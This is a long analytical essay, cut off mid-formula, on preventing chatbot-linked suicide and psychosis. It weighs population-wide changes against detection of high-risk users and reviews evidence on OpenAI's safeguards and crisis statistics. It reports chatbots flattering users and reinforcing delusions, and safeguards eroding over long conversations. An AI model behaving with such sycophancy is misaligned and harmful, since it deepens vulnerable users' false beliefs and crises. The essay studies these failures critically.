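Lewis, Hawton and Jones (1997), in *Strategies for preventing suicide*, used published research to compare strategies for reaching a British government target for fewer suicides. They considered hypothetical treatments that would cut the suicide rate of a high-risk group by 25%. Treating people recently discharged from hospital would reduce the national rate by about 2.6%, and treating people who came to general hospitals after harming themselves would reduce it by up to 5.8%. By implication, the first group accounted for about a tenth of suicides and the second for less than a quarter.

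The same study attributed 10.9% of suicides to unemployment. Lewis and colleagues concluded that population strategies were more likely to meet the target, and that the most feasible strategy was to make common methods of suicide less available.

The comparison favors unemployment policy because the 10.9% assumes that a government removes all of the effect of unemployment, while the treatments remove only a quarter of the suicides in each group. A policy that removed a quarter of the effect of unemployment would cut the national rate by about 2.7%, almost the same as treating discharged patients. The stronger finding is that high-risk strategies can prevent only a limited share of suicides. Even a perfect treatment for everyone who came to hospital after self-harm would prevent less than a quarter of them. The share is smaller still when a screening test misses people, and *Against a high-risk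 strategy in the prevention of suicide* describes a risk scale for self-harm patients whose high-risk group included only 26% of later cases. Later research has also mostly favored population strategies, although weaknesses in the studies may have hidden some of the benefit of treating people at high risk.

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to making suicide methods less available is a model that refuses to give any user information about them, however the user frames the request. A company can do this without identifying which users are suicidal, though it will sometimes frustrate novelists and nurses with legitimate questions.

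### What a company could change for everyone

Sycophancy is the obvious target. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training can teach a model to flatter. The effect may build up in a long conversation if a user voices a suspicion, the model says it has merit, and the user returns with a stronger version. If each exchange strengthened a belief by 2%, a hundred exchanges would make it about seven times as strong, compared with less than three times at 1%. Real beliefs don't grow at a fixed rate, but the example shows how a slightly less agreeable model could make a large difference to someone who talks to it all night, while other users would get only a little less praise.

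Breaks in long sessions are meant to reduce the number of exchanges. In August 2025 OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to pause during long sessions. A California law requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. More rules are coming. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures this year, 16 of which have become law. But a reminder that users can dismiss with one click is a weak measure, and the users most absorbed in a conversation are probably the most likely to dismiss it. A forced pause would be stronger but much more annoying, especially to a programmer in the middle of a long task.

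A company could also stop its models from telling users that they are conscious or in love. Zak Stein, the psychologist who founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition, argues that chatbots' humanlike manner leads people to attribute feelings to a system that has none. *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, from the Center for Humane Technology, describes his broader design rules. He wants a math tutor to teach math and give no life advice, and he wants praise to come from people rather than machines. He would make chatbots "boring, by design," so they are never more engaging than people.

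A chatbot's memory and persona could also strengthen a user's false beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it could also lead the chatbot to treat a theory from one conversation as established fact in the next. A persona with a name and a constant affectionate tone could make the theory harder to give up, because doubting it would feel like doubting a friend. A company could limit what memory carries over, for example by excluding beliefs about secret missions, or make the default persona more reserved. Limiting memory in this way requires software that can recognize such beliefs, so it brings back some of the problems of detection.

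Rose gave a rule for deciding how much evidence such measures need. Removing an abnormal exposure, as when people stop smoking, can to some extent be presumed safe, but advocates of adding a new protection, such as a drug, must produce adequate evidence of its safety. A measure that reaches everyone also exposes everyone to its side effects. Rose pointed to a World Health Organization (WHO) trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seemed to kill more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about 1 patient in 1,000 a year. *Combating Disease Mongering* says that people who accepted Rose's argument forgot these warnings.

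Under this rule, a company needs less evidence to remove flattery that its own training put in than to start interrupting people's conversations. The distinction is hard to draw because nobody knows how much warmth is normal for a chatbot. The presumption that removing flattery is safe would be wrong if a colder model drove away lonely people whom it was keeping alive. Even a rare harm could cancel the benefit, since a change that spared 2,000 people among a billion would do no net good if it also harmed one user in 500,000.

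### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI has tried both reducing sycophancy and withdrawing a model that many people loved. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

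On August 7 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time users protested against the removal. Some said the new model was cold, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite further protests, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

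Whether GPT-4o caused psychiatric harm is a separate question, but if retiring it prevented some delusions, the people who were spared would never know, while users who missed the model noticed the loss at once. Rose wrote that grateful patients are few in preventive medicine, because success is a non-event. The April reversal was easier because the flattery had become so crude that ordinary users disliked it and could see the improvement when it was removed. In August, OpenAI removed a model that many users enjoyed, and nobody could identify a person the change had saved.

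The usual commercial signals make this worse because ratings, subscriptions and hours of use reflect losses that users notice, but not cases of psychosis that were prevented. Signals of this kind had helped produce the April update. The Center for Humane Technology admits that a design like Stein's would make AI companions less profitable.

But the protests also make it harder to claim that each person loses only a little. Most users probably noticed little when GPT-4o disappeared. The loss could be serious for people who had talked to it every day for a year, and some of them may have been among the users the change was supposed to protect.

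### The public health camp

Some psychologists and campaigners now want governments to treat chatbots as a public health issue. Many of them met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on October 19 and 20, 2026, for a conference held by the AI Psychological Research Coalition (*Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). It was the coalition's first annual conference, and parents and lawyers attended alongside the researchers (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026). The organizers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities.

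"We are in a public health emergency," said Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and was a partner in the event. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research. One covers mental illness, including crises and deaths, while the other six cover wider effects, such as those on thinking, relationships, dependence and child development. The participants also planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated review of the evidence.

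The broad agenda reflects Stein's view that delusions and suicides are the "tip of the iceberg." He thinks the larger problem is that millions of people are coming to prefer intimacy with machines, which damages their ability to bond with people even if they never meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the university who helped convene the conference, surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students in one American state. Roughly two to four in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

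Stein's iceberg resembles Rose's, but Rose had measurements linking severe cases to the rest of the population. Similar evidence for chatbots would show that populations with more emotional attachment to chatbots also have more chatbot-linked delusions, or that the two rise and fall together over time. Prinstein's survey measured a preference at one time in one state, so it can't show whether chatbots created that preference or whether it leads to illness. If the mild and severe problems have different causes, making chatbots boring could reduce attachment without preventing many cases of psychosis.

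Prinstein (2025) told a US Senate committee that technology moves far more quickly than research, but that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act," given what psychologists already know about development. This fits Rose's rule well when the action is removing a harmful feature. It is less convincing for new interventions, because nobody has studied their side effects. The coalition's supporters also include campaigning groups such as Fairplay, which aims to protect children from large technology companies, and the coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy." That doesn't make its claims false, but calling the situation an "emergency" is partly a judgment about how to act under uncertainty, and the conference did not produce a count of cases.

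A more cautious group of over 30 experts reached a similar position earlier in the year, at an online workshop on January 29 that the World Health Organization supported and Delft University of Technology organized. According to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), they recommended recognizing generative AI use as a public mental health concern and wanted the response to cover all generative AI products, including those not designed for mental health. This is close to a population strategy, since it would apply to an assistant that drafts emails as well as to a therapy app. But the experts also asked for independent funding to test the effects, and for agreement on how chatbots should refer people in crisis, which is a measure for people at high risk.

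### Objections to Rose

Bruce Charlton, a British doctor, objected in 1995 that the population strategy threatens individual liberty. Healthy people are asked to change how they live for a benefit few of them will receive, and the authorities are encouraged to manage everyone's habits. Masley makes a version of the same objection when he wants companies to let an adult ask a chatbot to play God.

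The objection is weaker against a change of default than against a ban. Somebody at the company has to decide how agreeable the model will be, and few users chose the current setting. A company could make the safer version the default and let adults switch it off, but vulnerable users may be more likely to do so. In the two-group model with a relative risk of 25, cutting everyone's risk by 20% prevents 2,000 cases. If 10% of ordinary users and half of the vulnerable ones opt out, it prevents about 1,500. Preventing fewer cases may be reasonable in exchange for liberty. At a relative risk of 100, though, the number prevented falls to about 1,250, and most of the lost benefit would have gone to the vulnerable.

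Other critics fear that focusing on populations will displace the care of individual patients. UMass Boston's course notes *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary* call one such attack a straw man, because Rose wanted doctors to pursue both the causes of cases and the causes of incidence. He gave priority to the causes of incidence, but he wrote that the two strategies seldom have to compete. In practice they may compete for money and attention. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention that comes from the intuitive appeal of concentrating on those who seem most likely to benefit. A chatbot company feels that pull too, because it can announce a system that alerts a parent without making its product less pleasant for everyone else.

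The Canadian researchers Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued in 2008 that population measures can also widen health inequalities, because people who are already better off often benefit first. An anti-smoking campaign may reach educated professionals first and leave poorer smokers further behind. The average risk falls, but the people who were most exposed at the start gain the least. Frohlich and Potvin wanted public health agencies to add programs for vulnerable groups, designed with the people in those groups.

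Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that this depends on the kind of measure. Advice works only for people who have the means to follow it, while adding fluoride to a town's water protects even people who have never thought about their teeth. A less sycophantic chatbot is like fluoride because it reaches a sleepless user whether or not he wants it. A break reminder is more like advice because it depends on the user's judgment, which may be failing, and he may need another person to step in.

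## The case for protecting the users most at risk

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but ChatGPT could not then alert anyone else. The high-risk strategy is meant for cases like this, where a company could help a person in danger in ways that would be pointless or intrusive for everyone else.

Rose preferred the population strategy, but he granted that targeting people at high risk had advantages. Help goes where the need is greatest. Someone who learns that he is in danger has more reason to accept help than the average person does. Side effects are easier to justify because the possible benefit to each person is larger. The prevention paradox also becomes weaker. In the two-group model with a relative risk of 49, chatbots harm 1 in 4,000 vulnerable users each year, so halving that risk would spare 1 in 8,000 of them. A change for everyone that prevented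 a fifth of all cases would spare only 1 in 500,000 users. Targeting also lets other users keep the product they like, and the programmer in the middle of a long task isn't forced to pause.

Another argument is that no single reply suits everyone. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, imagine a user who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" A chatbot that responds literally will suggest calling the police or going into hiding, which is good advice for someone who is being chased but could strengthen the delusion of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Training the model to doubt such claims from everyone would leave the person in real danger without help, so the chatbot needs information about the user to give each of them a suitable reply.

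Garcia and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can reliably tell whether a user is delusional. A psychiatrist would consider the patient's history, usual state of mind and body language, most of which never appear in a chat. Even after a correct diagnosis, the right reply would depend on the patient. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to them, gently test it against reality or steer the conversation elsewhere.

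### How the systems work

The simplest detectors are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm." According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day Raine's parents sued, ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as violating its safety training, with stricter rules for minors and people who aren't logged in. OpenAI admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. The reported cases mostly involve long conversations, so the safeguards were least reliable for the people who most needed them.

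Until then, OpenAI's investigators had been searching for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how common disturbing conversations were, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times.

Classifiers that look at one message at a time miss signs that a user spreads over several days. Someone might describe his despair on Monday and ask a question on Thursday that seems harmless by itself. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to connect such messages (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

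OpenAI reports that safe responses increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. Within single long conversations, the increases were 50% and 16%. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both increases of 50%, but the first leaves four times as many failures. Graders gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some notes probably contain errors that could affect later conversations.

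Testers had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This supports the claim that a company can protect people at risk without making the product worse for others. But the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a user who is slowly becoming convinced that he has a secret mission may never trigger one.

Routing sends a sensitive message to a more careful model. GPT-5 came with a router that does this, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. The researcher, Steven Adler, had studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a discovery that could save the world. Adler wants OpenAI to scan its products for users at risk and to encourage people to start new chats more often. Users lose little when a harmless message, such as a novelist's murder scene, goes to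 the careful model by mistake. But if the careful model is nearly as good for these users, the company could give it to everyone and would not need the router.

### Teenagers and parental alerts

Minors are the easiest risk group to define, though not to detect. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would automatically give minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. For users who don't give their real age, a model estimates it from signals such as account age, hours of activity and conversation topics. On August 18 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and has now added alerts about eating disorders.

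Researchers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media were already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, so they repeated many of the tests after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

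Fowler (2026), who works at Common Sense, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. Across their wider testing they received four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in a smaller set of tests.

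OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. Alerts can take several hours to start after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and a spokesperson said most of the tests might have begun and ended before then. Common Sense replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. The delay may explain many of the failures on new accounts, but apparently not all of them. The delay is also dangerous, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the same evening the alerts are needed.

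The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Such a design could be reasonable because waiting reduces false alarms. A teenager who has written about self-harm for weeks is less likely to be joking or quoting a song. But waiting also misses someone who reveals a crisis for the first time, which may be when a parent knows least. The testers all posed as teenagers in trouble, so they could measure only missed cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts go to parents whose children are fine.

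Age prediction did worse. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and its replies mentioned being 13. The system also uses the account's age and activity patterns, so it may need more than a week, but a child can have many bad conversations in that time.

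ChatGPT's replies did not consistently improve even when it had information that the user was a teenager. Fowler reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterward, when responding to prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource. Referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay.

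Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told NPR, "At this point, we're recommending that teens don't use it" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. But a ban would also depend on recognizing teenagers. Without stronger age checks, the 13-year-olds who now claim to be adults would keep the adult version, while those who gave their real age would lose access or start lying.

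### Trusted Contact and human review

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects a possibly serious discussion of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and it suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
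3. Specially trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to talk about it. The message includes no transcript.

Trusted Contact is the most attractive form of the high-risk strategy. Users choose the contact in advance, can change the choice at any time, and learn of a possible alert before it goes out. A false alarm usually leads to an awkward phone call from a friend. But the feature can only help people who enroll. Someone with no close friends has nobody to name, and someone who intends to die may remove the contact. Like the safety summaries, Trusted Contact covers self-harm but not delusions, so it probably would not have helped the patient at UCSF.

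Human review is also hard at this scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. If classifiers flag 1.5 million users a week and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the work would take 125,000 hours a week, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. Meeting a one-hour target would also require night shifts. A team of 50 could review about 24,000 users a week, or 1.6% of those flagged, so software would have to screen out the rest before a person saw them.

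The reviewers can stop a false alarm from reaching a parent or friend, but they can't help a user whom the software has already ruled out.

### What a flag can predict

The figure of 1.5 million is realistic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that more than a million users a week were talking to ChatGPT about suicide, based on data OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI estimated the share at 0.15% of weekly users, which would be 1.5 million people out of a billion.

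Suppose the detector flags all of the roughly 1,700 users expected to die by suicide that week, which is a very generous assumption. About 1 in 880 flagged users would then die by suicide that week, a positive predictive value of 0.11%. The value would be lower if some of those who die never mention suicide to the chatbot.

| Share of the 1,700 whom the detector flags | Flagged users for each death | Deaths among users it doesn't flag |
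|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 880 | 0 |
| 50% | about 1,760 | 850 |
| 10% | about 8,800 | 1,530 |

The flag would still be very informative. In the first row, a flagged user is 667 times as likely to die that week as the average user, and even in the last row 67 times as likely. The predictive value is low because suicide in any given week is rare. A better reading of the same messages could raise it somewhat, but most flagged users really are suicidal and will survive the week. Their messages may not show what distinguishes them from those who will die.

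Psychiatry has also struggled for decades to predict who is at risk of suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time. Most of the studies had examined one factor at a time. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models that combine many factors. Their overall accuracy looked good, but for deaths, most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less.

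Low-risk ratings are not very reassuring either. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large et al., 2016) found that nearly half of the suicides during follow-up, which averaged about five years, occurred among patients rated lower-risk. About 95% of the patients rated high-risk did not die by suicide in that time.

Chatbot companies have more frequent data than these researchers had. A psychiatrist may see a patient once a month, while a chatbot may receive messages from the same person every night, including the night of a crisis. That could improve short-term prediction, but OpenAI has not published any test of its flags against later deaths. It would be unwise to assume that the classifiers have solved a problem that researchers could not solve in half a century.

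### What to do at low predictive value

Defenders of the high-risk strategy can reasonably argue that a company does not need to predict who will die to decide who should get a kind message. Someone who writes that he wants to die is in distress whether or not he dies that week. If he survives, the flag was wrong only as a prediction of death. The predictive value a company needs depends on how much an intervention helps people in danger and how much it harms everyone else.

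Suppose a warm message with a helpline number prevented 1 in 100 of the deaths among flagged users. In the best case, it would save 17 lives a week, or nearly 900 a year, and would mean showing a few lines of text to 1.5 million people a week. That seems well worth it, even if many of them find the text annoying. It would still be worth it if the detector flagged only a tenth of the people who would die and the message saved about 90 people a year. The message would do more harm if it made people feel that the chatbot was getting rid of them, which is a reason to add the number to a supportive reply instead of replacing the reply with it.

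Suppose OpenAI sent the police to every flagged user, and the visits prevented half of the deaths, or 850 a week. Officers would make 1.5 million visits, almost all to people who were not about to die. If even 1 visit in 1,000 led to a death, through panic or a violent confrontation, the visits would cause more deaths than they prevented. Many users would also stop confiding in the chatbot, so the detector would find fewer of those in danger. People were already angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users who threatened others, as Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes. At the time, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

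Alerts to parents and friends lie between these extremes. A false alarm may start a useful conversation, but it may also expose a teenager to an abusive parent, and a parent who gets false alarms every week will learn to ignore alerts. So it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for an alert than for a hotline number. This makes the October results harder to defend, because OpenAI may have had a reason to send few alerts, but that reason doesn't justify naming a hotline less often.

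### Whether the cases are concentrated

All of these systems help most if the harm falls mainly on a group that a company can recognize. The largest relevant survey so far is *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). In July 2025 Buck and Maheux, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 for it through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

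The participants completed a standard questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing those experiences were. Buck and Maheux put those who scored at least 20 in an elevated-risk group. Of the 846 participants who had used generative AI and passed the quality checks, 241 were in this group and 605 were at low risk.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk | Elevated-risk share of these users |
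|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 53 (22%) | 60 (10%) | 47% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 112 (46%) | 133 (22%) | 46% |
| Has discovered hidden truths through AI | 43 (18%) | 22 (4%) | 66% |
| AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 41 (17%) | 19 (3%) | 68% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they had 2.56 times the odds of using it several times a day (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83) and about twice the odds of starting six or more conversations on a day when they used it. Sessions typically lasted more than 30 minutes for 13% of the elevated-risk group and 10% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

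Heavy use would therefore be a poor way to identify vulnerable users. If a company treated everyone who used its chatbot several times a day as vulnerable, it would find only 53 of the 241 people at elevated risk, and 60 of the 113 people it flagged would be at low risk.

The delusion-like answers are more concentrated in the elevated-risk group, which was 28% of the users but about two-thirds of those who said AI had shown them hidden truths or plots against them. This gives the high-risk strategy some support, but less than it seems to, because the first questionnaire asks about suspicious and unusual thoughts and the second asks about similar thoughts involving AI. Paranoid people would score highly on both even if chatbots had no effect on them. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this possible overlap and point out that a survey taken at one time can't show whether chatbot use worsens symptoms,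 symptoms increase chatbot use, or something else causes both. A high score is not a diagnosis, and most of these young people will probably never develop a psychotic disorder.

The size of the group is an even bigger problem, because a company can't offer human review or special supervision to more than a quarter of its young adult users. A program that reached them all would be close to a population strategy. Perhaps the severe cases come from a much smaller group within the 28%, but we can't identify it from this survey. The histories of people who became ill would be better evidence, and researchers at Vanderbilt University and the blog Astral Codex Ten have begun to collect some.

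Other evidence on heavy users is also suggestive but doesn't establish what causes what. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The New York Times reported that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. Chatbot use may make people lonelier, or people may use chatbots more because they are already lonely.

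OpenAI's figures for teenagers show how an average can hide such users. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2% use it for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Although the company finds this reassuring, 1% of 10 million teenagers would be 100,000 people, and most of the severe harm could fall on them.

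### Combining the two strategies

Detection is more promising for suicide than for delusions. People who are thinking about suicide often say so in words a classifier can recognize, and many of them want help. Someone with a delusion usually doesn't think he is ill, so he has no symptom to report and no reason to accept a referral. This removes one of the main advantages Rose saw in the high-risk strategy. If the model has been agreeing with him for hours, its replies may also be contributing to the delusion. For delusions, a company should therefore rely more on making the model less sycophantic with everyone, and on tests that check the model's replies for signs of delusion.

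When a user may be suicidal, it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. If the signs are faint, the model could ask a gentle question, which has almost no downside and produces better evidence. If the user clearly states an intent to attempt suicide, the model should give a helpline number every time. An alert should be sent only after a trained person has reviewed the case.

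A second check of this kind can remove most false alarms. In the first section's example, a detector flagged 10,890 people, of whom 900 were in crisis. Suppose reviewers correctly keep 90% of those 900 and reject 95% of the false alarms. They would send alerts about 810 people in crisis and roughly 500 who are not, raising the positive predictive value from 8% to 62%. But they would send no alert about 190 of the 1,000 people in crisis, 100 missed by the detector and 90 by reviewers, who would still depend on the model's default behavior.

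Combining the two strategies also preserves most of the benefit of each. In the two-group model with 10,000 cases and a relative risk of 25, the change for everyone prevented 2,000 cases and the targeted program about 1,000. Together they would prevent about 2,800 if each worked as well alongside the other as it does alone. The total is slightly less than the sum because some vulnerable users would benefit from both. A company that relied on its detectors and kept a flattering model for everyone else would fail to prevent about 1,800 of those 2,800 cases.

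## What company chat logs show about how many users are in crisis

The estimate of 1.5 million suicidal users a week is based on figures that OpenAI published on October 27, 2025. The company looked for signs of three kinds of trouble in ChatGPT conversations and reported the percentages of weekly users and of messages that showed them.

| Signs | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at a billion users | Share of messages |
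|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. In the row on suicide, the message share includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user share excludes.

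Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Among a billion users, the three groups together could contain from 1.5 million to almost 3.7 million people, depending on the overlap. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, twice OpenAI's figure. The extra 1.2 million seem to be the users with heightened attachment, who may never have mentioned suicide.

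Attachment is also a different kind of problem from a crisis. In August 2026 McBain and colleagues published a study of publicly available AI conversations. According to epocrates, a medical information service, they proposed that future counts separate crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional use. Without such categories, the numbers are easy to misdescribe. For example, the figure in the title of the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* is probably far too low for distress, since OpenAI's percentages leave out most users who are merely sad or anxious.

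### What the shares measure

Each share is a weekly prevalence, the percentage of that week's ChatGPT users who wrote something OpenAI's system flagged as a sign of trouble. The UCSF patient would probably have been counted during both of her episodes. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years would probably also be counted if he wrote that his neighbors can hear his thoughts, even if the chatbot urged him to call his psychiatrist. He is not a new case, and the chatbot may have helped him.

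OpenAI's percentages describe what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, so they can't show how many delusions it encouraged. They also miss people who were in crisis during the week measured but only asked for help with their homework. Futurism nevertheless called the figures perhaps "our clearest insight yet" into crises that develop after a sycophantic chatbot keeps validating someone's delusions. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports the percentages correctly but says that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent," whereas OpenAI had written of "potential" planning or intent.

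The message shares give a rough idea of how much a flagged user writes about the problem. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, users with signs of psychosis or mania would send about four flagged messages a week, and users with heightened attachment about five. These averages could include a few people who send hundreds of flagged messages and many who send only one. The lawsuits mostly concern people who send hundreds, and OpenAI's figures don't show how many of them there are.

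### From a week to a year

If 1.5 million of a billion users show signs of crisis each week, the weekly counts add up to 78 million over a year, but that total counts many people more than once. Dividing it by the average number of weeks in which a flagged person shows signs gives the number of different people.

| Weeks with signs, per flagged person | Different people flagged in a year | Share of a billion users |
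|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 million | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.5 million | 2.0% |
| 12 | 6.5 million | 0.65% |
| 52 | 1.5 million | 0.15% |

This assumes the same billion people use ChatGPT all year. OpenAI could avoid guessing by counting the accounts its system flags at least once in twelve months. Even that count would not measure incidence, because many of the people flagged became suicidal before they used a chatbot.

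### Comparison with the general population

Surveys usually ask about suicidal planning over the past year. In the World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys, which covered 21 countries, about 0.6% to 0.7% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A US government survey found a higher share, 1.4%, among American adults in 2023. ChatGPT's users would match the international figure if the average flagged person showed signs in about 12 weeks of the year, and the American figure if the average person showed signs in five or six.

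If suicidal planning usually lasts only a week or two, OpenAI's 0.15% figure suggests that signs of it are more common among users than among the public. The gap would be wider if many users who make a plan never tell the chatbot. But OpenAI also counts suicidal intent without a plan, and some of its flags must be mistakes.

Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) combined studies from many countries and found that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at a given time. OpenAI's 0.07% is less than a fifth of that, even though it also includes mania. The gap isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI was looking for possible emergencies, while many people with a psychotic disorder are stable in an average week. If one in six people with a psychotic disorder had obvious symptoms and wrote about them to ChatGPT, they alone would make up about 0.07% of users.

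There are good reasons to expect more signs of crisis among chatbot users than among the public. Chatbot users tend to be young, and suicidal thoughts are especially common in young adults. Some people also turn to a chatbot because they are struggling. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported that more than 1 in 10 American adolescents and young adults were using chatbots for mental health advice, including about 1 in 5 of those aged 18 to 21. The researchers thought this was probably because chatbots cost little, answer immediately and feel private. People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from an interviewer. Chatbots may also have caused some of the signs.

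On the other hand, a person who uses ChatGPT only to tidy up work emails gives OpenAI nothing to detect, however badly he is doing. The user share for suicide counts only people who show explicit signs, and those who fear that someone will read their chats may avoid being explicit. Some of the most severely ill people don't use chatbots at all. Because some of these factors raise the shares and others lower them, the shares can't show whether ChatGPT's users are in better or worse mental health than other people.

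### The correction for classifier error

These comparisons have mostly treated OpenAI's flags as accurate. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The flagged users are a mixture of true cases that the system catches and other people whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

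Solving this for the true share gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen formula, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

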